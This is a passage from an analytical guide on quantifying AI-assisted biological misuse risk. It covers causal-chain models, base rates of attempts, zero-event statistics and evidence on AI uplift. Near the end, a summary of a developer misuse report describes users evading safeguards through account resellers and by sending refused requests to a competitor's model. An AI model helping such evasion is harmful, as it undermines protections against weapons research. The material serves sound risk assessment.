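To try out the chain, Walsh used results from an OpenAI study published in early 2024. The 100 participants completed five written tasks, which corresponded roughly to the five steps. Half had only the internet and half also had a chatbot. Biosecurity experts scored the accuracy of each answer out of 10. Walsh treated the scores as stand-ins for probabilities of success, drew one for each step, multiplied them and repeated this 10,000 times. The average probability of completing the chain was 0.005 without the chatbot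 and 0.017 with it. If a successful attack killed 100,000 people, a figure chosen for illustration, the expected toll of each attempt would be 500 deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it. The calculation does not include how often anyone would try.

The figures are poor estimates of real risk. A plan that scores 4 out of 10 doesn't have a 40% chance of working, because a single missing detail could make it worthless. Walsh acknowledges that developing a plan and carrying it out take different abilities, and calls the scenarios theoretical. The chatbots of early 2024 were also much weaker than today's.

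Walsh notes that OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the two halves of its sample, yet when the results for the five steps are multiplied together, the total is more than three times as high with the chatbot. An average improvement of about 28% at each step would produce this increase, since 1.28⁵ is about 3.4. An improvement of that size could be real but too small for a study of 100 people to detect. It could also be noise, which multiplication can compound into a large apparent effect. An assessor should therefore not treat "no significant difference" at each step as evidence of no difference overall, or treat the tripled total as an established effect.

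Walsh uses the same five steps with and without AI, reasoning that the tools of the time could not reliably replace or eliminate a step. That assumption needs rechecking for newer systems, because the number of steps affects who is likely to succeed.

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) compares the danger from many people with few resources with the danger from a few powerful actors. It models risk as a chain of independent steps. The chance of success at each step is low for weak actors, rises steeply with power and then levels off. Although the model has many weak actors and very few powerful ones, a powerful actor is the most likely source of any attack or accident that happens. With fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

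The same pattern appears with simpler invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 weak actors and 10 powerful ones all make an attempt. Each weak actor has a 10% chance of success at each step, and each powerful actor has an 80% chance.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes by 1,000 weak actors | Expected successes by 10 powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 3.3 |

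Cutting the number of steps from five to two roughly doubles the powerful actors' successes but multiplies the weak actors' by 1,000. If AI can remove a whole step, by doing the work or making it unnecessary, it may therefore matter most for attackers who currently have almost no chance.

Montague (2023) summarises Sandberg and Nelson as arguing that weak actors, as a group, account for most of the danger. Their abstract supports this only when the chain is short. They add that if the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do.

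The number of steps in this kind of model partly depends on who draws the chain. Splitting production into two steps does not make the attack any harder, so the probabilities of the two steps should multiply to the original figure. A step with a 20% chance of success, for example, might become two with chances of 40% and 50%. If the assessor instead gives every step the same difficulty, splitting one makes the whole attack look harder and weak actors look less dangerous. The comparison between actors is only informative if the steps are real, separate obstacles.

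### Alternative routes and repeated attempts

The multiplication formula covers a single route, in which every step has to succeed. If attackers can try several independent routes and need only one to work, the assessor multiplies the chances of failure instead:

P(at least one route succeeds) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …

Suppose the group of four has a 2% chance of completing the whole attack if it makes its weapon and a 4% chance if it steals one. If it can try both, and failure on one has no effect on the other, its chance is 1 − 0.98 × 0.96, or about 5.9%. If it has to commit to one, its chance is between 2% and 4%, depending on how likely it is to choose each. Murray and colleagues treat having to commit to one method as a separate kind of calculation, since trying one method can rule out another, for example by exposing the attackers.

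The calculation changes if the routes share steps. Suppose the group has two independent ways to acquire the agent, each with a 50% chance of success, and a 4% chance of completing everything after that. It has a 75% chance of acquiring the agent in at least one of these ways, so the chance of completing the whole chain is 0.75 × 0.04 = 3%. If the assessor treated these as two complete routes with a 2% chance each, the answer would be nearly 4%. That is about a third too high, because the assessor would have given the group two separate chances to produce the agent, avoid detection and release it.

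An assessor also has to decide how attackers choose a route. The Homeland Security assessment assigned a probability to each choice, as though terrorists picked their targets and methods at random. The National Academies committee objected that terrorists pursue their own goals and watch what defenders do. If defenders made theft much harder, more groups would try to make their weapons instead of stealing them, and fixed probabilities would not reflect this change. The committee recommended deriving the choices from the attackers' aims and the defences they face.

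Repeated attempts can also raise the chance of success. If a group has a 20% chance of succeeding at production on each try, and the tries are independent, it has a 49% chance of at least one success in three tries (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). But the tries may not be independent. If one group in five has the necessary skill and always succeeds, while the other four always fail, the chance that a randomly chosen group succeeds stays at 20% however many times it tries. Real groups are probably somewhere in between, and may also learn from their failures.

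Extra tries within one plot, such as three tries at production, belong in the probability for that step. If the group starts again from the beginning a year later, that counts as another attempt in the frequency. Including the same tries in both would count them twice.

Attackers who succeed once may also strike again. Suppose that after each successful attack, they have a probability λ of carrying out another before being stopped. The expected number of attacks is then 1 + λ + λ² + …, or 1 / (1 − λ). With λ at 0.9, this is 10. The National Academies committee found that the Homeland Security model used a formula that gave 1.25, and that a replacement formula gave 91. The model multiplied the harm by this number, so the errors greatly distorted its estimates. The correct formula also assumes that λ stays the same, but the committee thought that any detected attack would change the chances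 of the next one.

### Errors of judgement

People can divide up a scenario correctly and still misjudge its probability, partly because extra detail can make a story seem more likely. Each added condition can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this error the conjunction fallacy. In one of their experiments, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the following year. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The average estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. The second probability cannot be higher, because any year with both events is also a year with a break in relations. The invasion gave the forecasters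 a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

A misuse scenario is a detailed story that explains why each event happens, so readers are prone to the same mistake. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps helps, because the product cannot be larger than any one of them. But the story can still affect the individual estimates. Experts who read a gripping account of the group of four before estimating how often such groups form may give too high an answer.

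Assessors can also err by leaving out causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be to blame. People who saw the full diagram assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw the diagram without three branches, which the first group had blamed for 39% of failures. The second group should therefore have assigned about 47% to other problems, but assigned only 14%. Car mechanics were also insensitive to the missing branches. In addition, people judged a cause more important when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one, so the way an assessor splits a step can affect how much weight experts give it.

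A branch missing from a diagram of ways to carry out an attack is usually a route to success, so the diagram understates the risk. The "leak" term that Murray and colleagues set to zero is meant to cover such routes. Even a small leak can matter when the modelled routes are unlikely to succeed. If those routes have a 2% chance and the omitted ones have 1%, the estimate misses about a third of the total. Leaving out an obstacle overstates the risk. In the original example, an assessor who forgot that the group had to escape detection would double the estimate.

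The third error is to multiply many guesses that are all a little too low. People are often reluctant to say that something is nearly certain. Suppose each step really has a 90% chance of success and an expert says 80%. The expert's estimate for the whole chain is then 41% instead of 66% with four steps, 11% instead of 35% with ten steps, and 2.3% instead of 17% with 17 steps, which is more than seven times too low. An assessor who rounds every estimate up to be safe will overestimate the chain's probability for the same reason.

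For example, in *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom* (2015), the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each and multiplied these to get about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprising result doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, but 50% looks too low for the later stages, because a candidate who had survived the first few would probably have been stronger than Silver first thought. Similarly, attackers who get past the first step of a chain are more likely to be skilled.

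The Homeland Security chain had much more room for this error. The National Academies committee reports that the probability of a typical scenario, given the use of a particular agent, was around one in ten billion. The number is partly small for a legitimate reason, because the assessment divided the total probability among a huge number of paths and added them up again afterwards. But nobody can tell by intuition whether a number that small should be ten times larger.

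As one precaution, the assessor can ask experts about several steps together before showing them the details. The experts might estimate the chance that a group gets from acquisition to a usable weapon, and the assessor can compare that with the product of their estimates for the individual steps. If the broad estimate is 10% and the product is 0.5%, the experts may have overlooked an obstacle when they gave the broad estimate, or they may have underestimated the chance of success at each step. The assessor should find out which before using either number.

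## Estimating how often attacks are attempted when few are on record

The working formula includes the number of attempts per year, which was simply assumed to be 0.2 in the example of the four would-be attackers. The estimated risk is proportional to this number, so if the true figure is 2, the risk is ten times higher. Assessors have records of many cyberattacks but only a few dozen biological attacks. Most of those biological attacks killed nobody, and there is no recorded case of a terrorist starting an epidemic.

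### The historical record

The usual starting point is the Global Terrorism Database, a public record of more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. By one count, 33 of the attacks up to 2019 were biological, and together they killed nine people and injured 806. An article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center gives 38 for the same database and years. Either count is about 0.02% of the total.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses a different compilation, which lists 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 and 24 "biocrimes", committed for private motives such as revenge or money, between 1990 and 2015. That is about one of each per year. Other estimates cited in the paper run from 0.35 to 3.5 a year, a tenfold range for events that have already happened. Much of the disagreement is probably about what to count, since the lists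 include hoaxes, threats and attacks that hurt no one.

The two best-known cases are poor guides to the risk of a deliberate epidemic. Aum Shinrikyo attacked Tokyo with a chemical weapon after failing to make biological ones, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie say the cult sought in order to cause human extinction. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, but anthrax does not spread from person to person, and the suspect was a scientist who studied it. Righetti finds no case in which terrorists successfully used a contagious pathogen.

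Millett and Snyder-Beattie list 18 uses or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000. One Japanese attack in China led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people, more than the 10,000 deaths that Righetti requires for an epidemic. So the statement that nobody has deliberately caused an epidemic on this scale is true only of terrorists and other non-state attackers.

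The databases also miss attempts. *Terrorist Attacks Against COVID-19-Related Targets during the Pandemic Year 2020* explains that the Global Terrorism Database excludes threats, conspiracies and planning, so attackers had to be literally "out the door" to count. The database also excludes state terrorism and depends on media reports. An assessor wants to know how many groups start working toward an attack, but this database mostly records those that got as far as carrying one out.

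Other sources count steps that come before an attack. Righetti cites a database of 581 attempts by violent non-state actors to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of the 130 biological attempts, 26 succeeded. He also cites case histories by the researcher Seth Carus, who found 14 cases of terrorist interest in biological weapons during the twentieth century, eight of which led to acquisition. These success rates, 20% and 57%, partly reflect how much easier it is to learn about successes.

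Nobody knows how many plots stay out of public view. American police forces have no general duty to report ideologically motivated plots they stop at state or local level, and they may prefer to keep quiet. For one toxin, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it, which is over 30 times the rate of public incidents.

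Cyberattacks are also severely undercounted, but analysts have ways to correct for it. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compare the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024 with an estimate of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide. Underreporting explains only part of the gap, because the two figures cover different places and different kinds of cost. The larger estimate draws on surveys that ask businesses and individuals whether they have been victims. Surveys like these can't count failed biological plots, which have no victims. When Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method to biological risk, they judged the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold.

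### What a record of no events can show

Suppose an assessor counts only epidemics that terrorists caused deliberately and that killed more than 10,000 people. There have been none in the past 50 years. If the chance of one is p each year, and the years are independent, the probability of a clean record over n years is

P(no events in n years) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the constant annual probability p at which a record with no events would have a 5% chance. Any higher p would make that record less likely. For 50 years, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8% a year. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides three by the number of years and gives 6%.

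An upper bound isn't a best estimate, though, and the risk formula needs something closer to an average. The simplest average, zero events divided by 50 years, is zero, which nobody believes. The Bayesian solution is to start with a prior, a spread of belief about p from before looking at the record, and then update it. With a standard family of priors that has two parameters, a and b, the average estimate after n years without an event is

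a / (a + b + n)

A uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 100% as equally likely, has a = b = 1 and gives an estimate of 1/52, or 1.9% a year. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians designed so that the result would not depend on the scale used to express the probability, has a = b = ½ and gives 0.5/51, or 1.0% a year. Both are reasonable defaults, but the estimate from the uniform prior is about twice as high.

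Neither prior describes what anyone thought beforehand. Each starts from an average of 50% a year, which implies that terrorists would cause an epidemic every other year. An assessor who starts from an average of 0.1%, using a = 1 and b = 999, gets 1/1,050 after 50 years without such an epidemic. That is still about 0.1%, so the estimate is little more than the starting assumption.

A record with no attacks is good evidence against high rates but barely helps distinguish between low ones. If the chance of an attack were 10% a year, the probability of 50 years without one would be about 0.5%. At 0.1% a year it would be about 95%, and at 0.01% about 99.5%. The record fits the last two rates almost equally well, even though they differ tenfold in expected deaths.

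The choice of start year also changes the result:

| Years without an event | 95% upper bound | Average, uniform prior | Average, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 25 | 11% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

There are arguments for several start dates. An earlier start adds data, but years in which no small group could have made such a weapon tell us little about years in which some could. Starting later makes the data more relevant but leaves so little of it that the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Many assessors start in 1970 because the database does, which is convenient but unrelated to the risk.

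The definition of an event matters just as much. If the assessor lowers the threshold to five deaths and treats the anthrax letters as one attack, the count for 1970 to 2019 is one, and the Jeffreys estimate rises from 1.0% to 2.9% a year. With no minimum number of deaths, the rate is about 0.7 a year. If attacks by states count and the period begins in 1915, the record includes a deliberate epidemic, from the Japanese attack. An assessor should therefore fix the definition and the start year before calculating the rate, and show how the answer changes with other reasonable choices.

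The estimates so far are for successful attacks, but the working formula uses the rate of attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, as in the original example, an upper bound of 6% a year on successful attacks allows for up to three attempts a year. At the example's rate of 0.2 attempts a year, the chance of seeing no successful attacks in 50 years is about 82%. The absence of an epidemic is therefore compatible with anything from no attempts at all to attempts by several groups every year.

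For the same reason, a few years without a successful attack since capable chatbots appeared are weak evidence that AI has made no difference. Even if AI tripled the rate of successful attacks from 0.004 to 0.012 a year, as in the earlier table, the chance of seeing none in five years would fall only from 98% to 94%.

### Borrowing a rate from other kinds of violence

Because so few attacks are on record, assessors estimate the rate of attempts from a reference class, a set of sufficiently similar past events. One of the most explicit examples is Righetti's estimate for biological terrorism. He expresses rates as attempts per million people per year, and he defines an attempt as working for at least a month to make a virus in order to cause an epidemic.

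Righetti begins with people who have pursued biological, chemical or similar weapons, and asks whether each might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. He counts 13 relevant cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom seem to have had a STEM degree. A separate database built by the researcher Rose Hadshar suggested about two STEM graduates who might have switched to an epidemic agent. The true number could be higher because some plots are secret, or lower because making a virus is such a specific ambition. Righetti assumes these effects cancel out and uses two cases in 30 years. Dividing by 200 million person-years gives 0.01 attempts per million people a year.

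The estimated rate depends on the denominator as well as the number of cases. Two hundred million person-years is about 6.7 million people over 30 years. By Righetti's figures, that is close to the number of American STEM graduates with enough money to make an attempt, but he puts the worldwide number at 20 million. If the two cases came from a worldwide search, the rate would be about 0.003 per million person-years, a third of his figure.

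His second reference class is other extreme violence, including mass shootings, serial killings, suicides by airline pilots and attempts to assassinate American presidents. He thinks epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than any of these, but worries that the records miss many attempts. He ends up assuming that it is about as common as publicly listed presidential assassination attempts, which he puts at 32 per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million. This denominator seems too small for the whole United States, which had about 140 million people even in 1945 and would have reached 400 million person-years in less than three years. Measured against all Americans since the war, the rate would be tens of times lower. The figure of 0.1 makes sense only for a much narrower group, or as a generous allowance for unrecorded attempts.

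A third approach, used by Righetti, takes the number of people who hold views that could motivate an epidemic, such as some doomsday beliefs, and multiplies it by the share of people with other extreme views who act on them violently. This gives between 0.00002 and 0.01 per million, which he treats as a lower bound because it covers only three ideologies. He treats the much higher answers from his survey of experts and forecasters as an upper bound.

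The results span several orders of magnitude, and he combines them by judgement:

| | People with the means | Attempts per million people a year (90% range) | People able to succeed | Attempts a year by people able to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 22,000 | 0.007 |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 100,000 | 0.003 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) | 49,000 | 0.0005 |

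The last column is the product of the two before it and sums to about 0.01, which matches Righetti's estimate of a 1% chance of an attack each year. Unusually, he first estimates how many people could make the weapon and get it past the practical obstacles, then how many of those people would try. His 1% therefore leaves out everyone who would try and fail. An assessor who used it as the number of attempts in the working formula, and then multiplied by the chance of completing the chain, would count the same obstacles twice.

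If the rates apply to everyone in each group, including those who would fail, they imply a much larger number of attempts. STEM graduates would make 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 attempts a year and others would make 2, or about 2.6 a year worldwide and nearly 80 in 30 years. STEM graduates alone would account for about 18, compared with the two cases used in the estimate. The public record may miss most of these attempts, which isn't absurd given what specialists told Righetti about the toxin. But a reader who finds 80 serious attempts implausible has a reason to lower the rates, even without knowing any virology.

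The estimated frequency also depends on what counts as an attempt. Righetti estimates from past plots, surveys and other evidence that, of the people who put in one month of effort, 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. Defining an attempt as a year of work instead of a month would therefore reduce the count to about a twelfth. Those longer attempts would also be much more likely to succeed, so the frequency and the success probability must use the same definition.

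### Failed plots and near misses

Engineers often learn about rare accidents from near misses, and some of the same reasoning applies to attacks. Suppose investigators find three plots in 50 years that went as far as an attempted release. If 40% of such attempts succeed, three of them would produce 1.2 successful attacks on average, or 2.4% a year. This estimate uses more information than a count of zero successful attacks, but it depends on a judgment about how likely each attempt was to succeed. A sceptic who puts that chance at only 4% would get 0.24% a year from the same three plots.

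Assessors can disagree widely about how close Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme came to succeeding. One might call it a near miss because the cult had the motive and the money, while another might conclude from its repeated failures that it was never close. Both could be right about different steps towards an attack. The programme clearly counts as an attempt, whatever its chance of success.

It seems better to use failed plots to estimate how many people attempt attacks, and the causal chain to estimate how many would succeed. An assessor who counts a failed plot as "half an attack" has already factored in its chance of success and should not multiply by that chance again.

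Unseen plots remain a problem, because a group that gives up quietly after two months may leave no trace, while one that buys something suspicious may appear in three databases. The number of foiled plots also depends on how hard the police are looking. If a government doubles its counterterrorism staff and finds twice as many plots, the number of attempts may not have changed.

### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

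Small attacks are more common than large ones, and the relationship is often regular enough to tempt analysts to extend it. In a power law, the chance that an attack kills at least x people falls in proportion to x raised to a fixed negative power. Millett and Snyder-Beattie take an exponent of 0.5 from earlier studies of biological and chemical terrorism:

P(at least x deaths) = x^(−0.5)

If the chance that an attack kills at least N people is N^(−0.5), each tenfold increase in N makes such an attack about three times rarer. With one attack a year, the chance of one that kills at least 10,000 people would be 10,000^(−0.5), or 1% a year.

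The formula fits the biological record badly. It predicts that about a third of attacks kill at least ten people, so around 16 of the 50 attacks in 50 years should have done so. None did, since all the biological attacks in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2019 killed nine people in total. The formula assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but most of these killed no one. If the anthrax letters count as one attack, there were at most five fatal attacks in those 50 years, or 0.1 a year. Using that rate instead cuts the estimate for 10,000 deaths from 1% to 0.1%.

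Attacks that kill thousands may also work differently from attacks that kill one or two. A poisoning harms the people it reaches, while a contagious disease can keep spreading after the attackers have finished. A trend fitted to small attacks may therefore not hold for large ones. Small errors in the exponent also matter more for larger attacks. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 makes an attack with 10,000 deaths 2.5 times less likely, and one with 5 billion deaths about nine times less likely.

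Millett and Snyder-Beattie were estimating the risk of human extinction, so they looked at attacks that would kill more than 5 billion people. They call this model "naive" and use it as one of three. They assume that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks with more than 5 billion deaths would end in extinction, which gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million from terrorism. A similar calculation for wars, which have killed more people and have better data, gives 0.5 in a million from biological warfare.

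Another of their estimates comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference. The median answer was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, or about 200 in a million per year if the risk is spread evenly. The authors regard the answers as highly subjective.

The remaining estimate starts from a study of laboratory accidents, which put the annual chance that certain American research on dangerous viruses would accidentally start a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse, which the study rated about as serious, and multiply by four to cover the rest of the world, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause extinction, a number they admit is somewhat arbitrary, and arrive at an annual extinction risk of 0.016 to 0.8 in a million.

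The three methods give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 10,000. For assessing the risk of epidemics rather than extinction, the intermediate figure from the laboratory study is more useful than the final one. Half of that intermediate figure, or 0.008% to 0.4% a year, represents deliberate misuse.

On a common scale, the estimates so far look like this:

| Method | Chance of a deliberate epidemic per year |
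|---|---|
| No events in 50 years, uniform prior | 1.9% |
| No events in 50 years, Jeffreys prior | 1.0% |
| Power law, one attack a year | 1% |
| Power law, fatal attacks only | 0.1% |
| Misuse half of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's laboratory estimate | 0.008–0.4% |
| Righetti's model without AI | 0.15% (90% range 0.02–1.4%) |

The comparison is rough because the laboratory estimate is for a global pandemic and the others are for more than 10,000 deaths. Several of the figures lie between 0.1% and 1%, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods draw on much the same history and whoever applies them knows roughly what answer would seem reasonable. If a typical attempt has a 2% chance of success, a range of 0.1% to 1% for epidemics corresponds to between one attempt every 20 years and one every two years. An assessor could defensibly use that whole range in the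 simulation, since choosing a single value would hide most of the uncertainty about the risk.

### Why the past rate may not hold

Every method so far works only if people keep trying about as often as they used to. But some people may have the motive and never try because they expect to fail. Suppose that 1,000 people in the world would like to cause an epidemic, and that each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of trying in any given year. That gives 0.2 attempts a year. If AI made success look likely enough to raise that chance to 1 in 500, there would be 2 attempts a year, even if the number of people with the motive stayed the same.

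Some evidence suggests that difficulty puts people off attempting attacks. Righetti cites work on the Islamic State in which people explicitly gave difficulty as a reason for the lack of attacks with contagious agents. Aum Shinrikyo's switch to chemicals fits this. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the attacks of 11 September 2001 because of its scale and complexity. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that Aum Shinrikyo, or the American bomber Ted Kaczynski, might have pursued viruses if they'd had access to modern biology.

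Other evidence suggests that motive is the main limit. Most terrorists want attention for a cause more than they want as many deaths as possible, and a contagious disease would also kill their own supporters. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, says in Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism." Bombs and guns would still be easier for most of those who do. COVID-19 showed what a pandemic can do, yet it does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to the Islamic State or al-Qaeda. Motive may be less of a limit for people who act alone, since they have fewer allies whom a disease could kill.

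The rarity of attacks by trained biologists is the strongest evidence that lack of motive is what limits attacks, but the group is small. Righetti's 150,000 laboratory biology PhDs amount to at most 4.5 million person-years over three decades. None is known to have tried to start an epidemic, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/4.5, or about 0.7 attempts per million people a year. If AI gave the same ability to 20 million STEM graduates and they tried at that rate, there would be about 13 attempts a year. The real rate is probably far lower, but there are too few biologists for their record to show that.

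Righetti assumes that AI affects intent. In his scenario with capable AI, the rate of attempts doubles for STEM graduates and for others but stays the same for PhDs. His reasoning might support a larger increase for the graduates. At baseline, he gives PhDs ten times the graduates' rate, partly because people who expect to succeed are more likely to try. In the scenario, AI raises the graduates' chance of success in the laboratory from about 1% to 11%, more than halfway to the 20% he gives PhDs without AI. If expected success explains most of the tenfold difference, the graduates' rate should much more than double. But doubling may be enough if the difference mostly reflects biologists' greater awareness of the option, and there are no data to show which explanation is right.

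A chatbot could also make an attack sound easier without making it easier, and people might then try and fail. That would raise the number of attempts and lower the average chance of success, so an assessor who adjusted only the number of attempts would overestimate the risk. Some of the failed attempts could still kill people, or expose a group that would otherwise have done something else.

Attempts may also come in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, by a count that Righetti cites, and about half of the later attackers had no link to a group. Studies of mass shootings suggest that publicity encourages imitators, so a single well-publicised attack could make the old rate obsolete within weeks. An average over 30 years doesn't show whether attempts were spread evenly or packed into a few years, which matters to a health system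 that has to respond to them.

For these reasons, the number of attempts with AI should be a separate input with its own range. Copying the baseline figure into the second column means assuming that AI has no effect on who tries.

### What developers' misuse reports add

AI companies can see what people ask for while they are still working, which historians of terrorism cannot. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes five cases involving scientists the company blocked. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

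The first case began when Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed project, at a military research institute, aimed to find changes that would make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

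In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a virus with pandemic potential. Safeguards had confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the help was mostly clerical. In the third, a reseller had more than a dozen customers, one of whom used a much stronger model to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The remaining two researchers were studying toxins, largely with medical aims, and one asked Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports.

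None of the five cases is known to be an attempted attack. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it presents the cases as evidence of sensitive research by state-linked institutions, not of an imminent attack with Claude's help. An assessor who divided the five cases by the report's nine months would get almost seven a year, but this would be a rate of sensitive research cases, not of known attempts. The same research could lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and even the researchers might not know which their superiors wanted. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought their work was basic or defensive.

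The cases are also not a random sample, because Anthropic chose them from the most notable activity it had found. A separate search of 30 days of activity associated with what the company calls adversarial state institutions gives a better idea of what is typical. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Multiplying by 12 gives more than 400 a year, but that figure would mostly reflect Claude's popularity among scientists rather than the amount of weapons work.

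Detection also distorts the record. People who announce a wish to kill are easy to catch, and Anthropic regards such openness as a sign that someone is not very sophisticated. More capable actors give innocent explanations, and some use services that do not keep their conversations or run models themselves, where no company can see them. A rise in the number of cases from one report to the next could mean more misuse, better detection or a broader definition. There is also no clear way to count people, since one reseller's account may serve a dozen customers and one customer may return under several names.

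Outsiders can't check most of this. The National (2026) quotes a social-media user who complained that Anthropic keeps making claims nobody can verify. Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries to protect the scientists, which is a reasonable motive, but without them an assessor can't confirm that two cases are separate or look for them in other records.

The report is more useful for deciding which scenarios to model. Four of the five cases describe a link to a state institution or programme, and none resembles Righetti's lone attacker. This is a reason to include a scenario about state-backed scientists, but not to change the estimated number of lone attackers, because a company that searches for state-linked activity will mostly find cases of that kind.

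Companies could better estimate how often attacks are attempted by comparing their cases. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching a sample, marking it and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second sample. Suppose that one company identifies 20 suspicious groups and another identifies 15, with five groups on both lists. The second company has found a quarter of the first company's groups. If it finds a quarter of all groups, there are about 60. The method requires the two searches to be independent, and these would not be. Companies warn each other about users they have banned, and the platform in Anthropic's first case sent requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Both practices increase the overlap between the lists, which makes the estimated total too low. Groups that avoid commercial models would not appear on either list. The estimate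 would also be a count of suspicious groups, so someone would still have to judge how many of them were trying to make a weapon.

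## Estimating what AI adds to each step

The invented example assumed that a chatbot doubled the group's chance of completing production, from 20% to 40%. A real assessor has to estimate that change, and no test measures it directly. Tests measure how many questions a model answers correctly, how good a plan someone writes with its help, or how many novices finish a laboratory task. The assessor has to judge how much such a result would change a particular attacker's chance of completing a particular step.

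### From a test result to a probability

The simplest method is to multiply the baseline by a ratio taken from a trial. If people with AI succeed at a task 1.5 times as often as people without it, a 20% chance becomes 30%. This fails for steps that already go well, since multiplying a 50% chance by 2.5 gives 125%. Odds avoid the problem. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. If p is the baseline probability and AI multiplies the odds by k, then

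new probability = kp / (1 − p + kp)

With k = 2, a step's chance of success rises from 20% to 33%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%. The two methods give almost the same answer for very unlikely steps.

Whether the test resembles the step matters more. Suppose a trial finds that AI doubles the odds of success on written tasks, and the assessor thinks it equally likely that this effect carries over fully to real production or not at all. The chance of production is then 33% if the effect carries over and 20% if it doesn't, which averages to about 27%. The simulation should model the two cases separately instead of using the average, because if written results carry over at one step, they probably carry over at others too.

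As with the number of attempts, copying the baseline value for a step means assuming that AI has no effect on it. An assessor who keeps the baseline values for acquisition, detection and release needs a reason for each.

### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Cost | Realism | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks) | Low once someone has written it | Low, with no human user and no physical work | Easy to rerun on a new model, but uninformative once models solve nearly all of it |
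| Expert red-teaming (specialists probe a model for dangerous help) | Moderate, and specialists are scarce | Moderate, with real conversations but often no comparison group | Specialists must repeat it for each model |
| Randomised trial with human users | High | High for physical work, lower for written plans | Fast, because models and users both change |
| Incident reports | Low for the assessor | Real attackers, but no record of how they would have done without AI | They describe older models, and biology has few cases |

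A randomised trial assigns people at random to work with or without AI, so that any difference between the groups is due to either AI or chance. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such trials in biology, cybersecurity and other fields. They consider benchmarks alone poor predictors of real effects, and note that red-teaming often lacks the structure needed to show cause and effect. Red-teaming is still useful for finding out whether a model can give a particular kind of dangerous help at all.

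In a trial, the comparison group needs ordinary tools, but search engines now include AI answers, so a group with "internet only" may be getting AI help anyway. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, lists this as a known difficulty. People in the comparison group can also cheat more easily than patients in a drug trial, because anyone can open a chatbot at home. One remedy researchers suggested to Paskov and colleagues is an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to cheating without losing their pay and the trial's organizers can exclude their data.

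Researchers also can't recruit terrorists for a trial, so they use students, who have different motives and usually less at stake. Some participants barely know how to use a chatbot, and the same person might get much more out of the same model after six months of practice. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know what people will be able to do with it in a few years, but a trial measures only what they can do now.

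The model may also change during a study, because companies update models without notice. One researcher found that a model had begun refusing requests it used to accept. Paskov and colleagues report a proposal that developers give researchers a fixed version for the length of the study. Even then, testing the next model means recruiting new participants, whereas a benchmark only needs to be run again.

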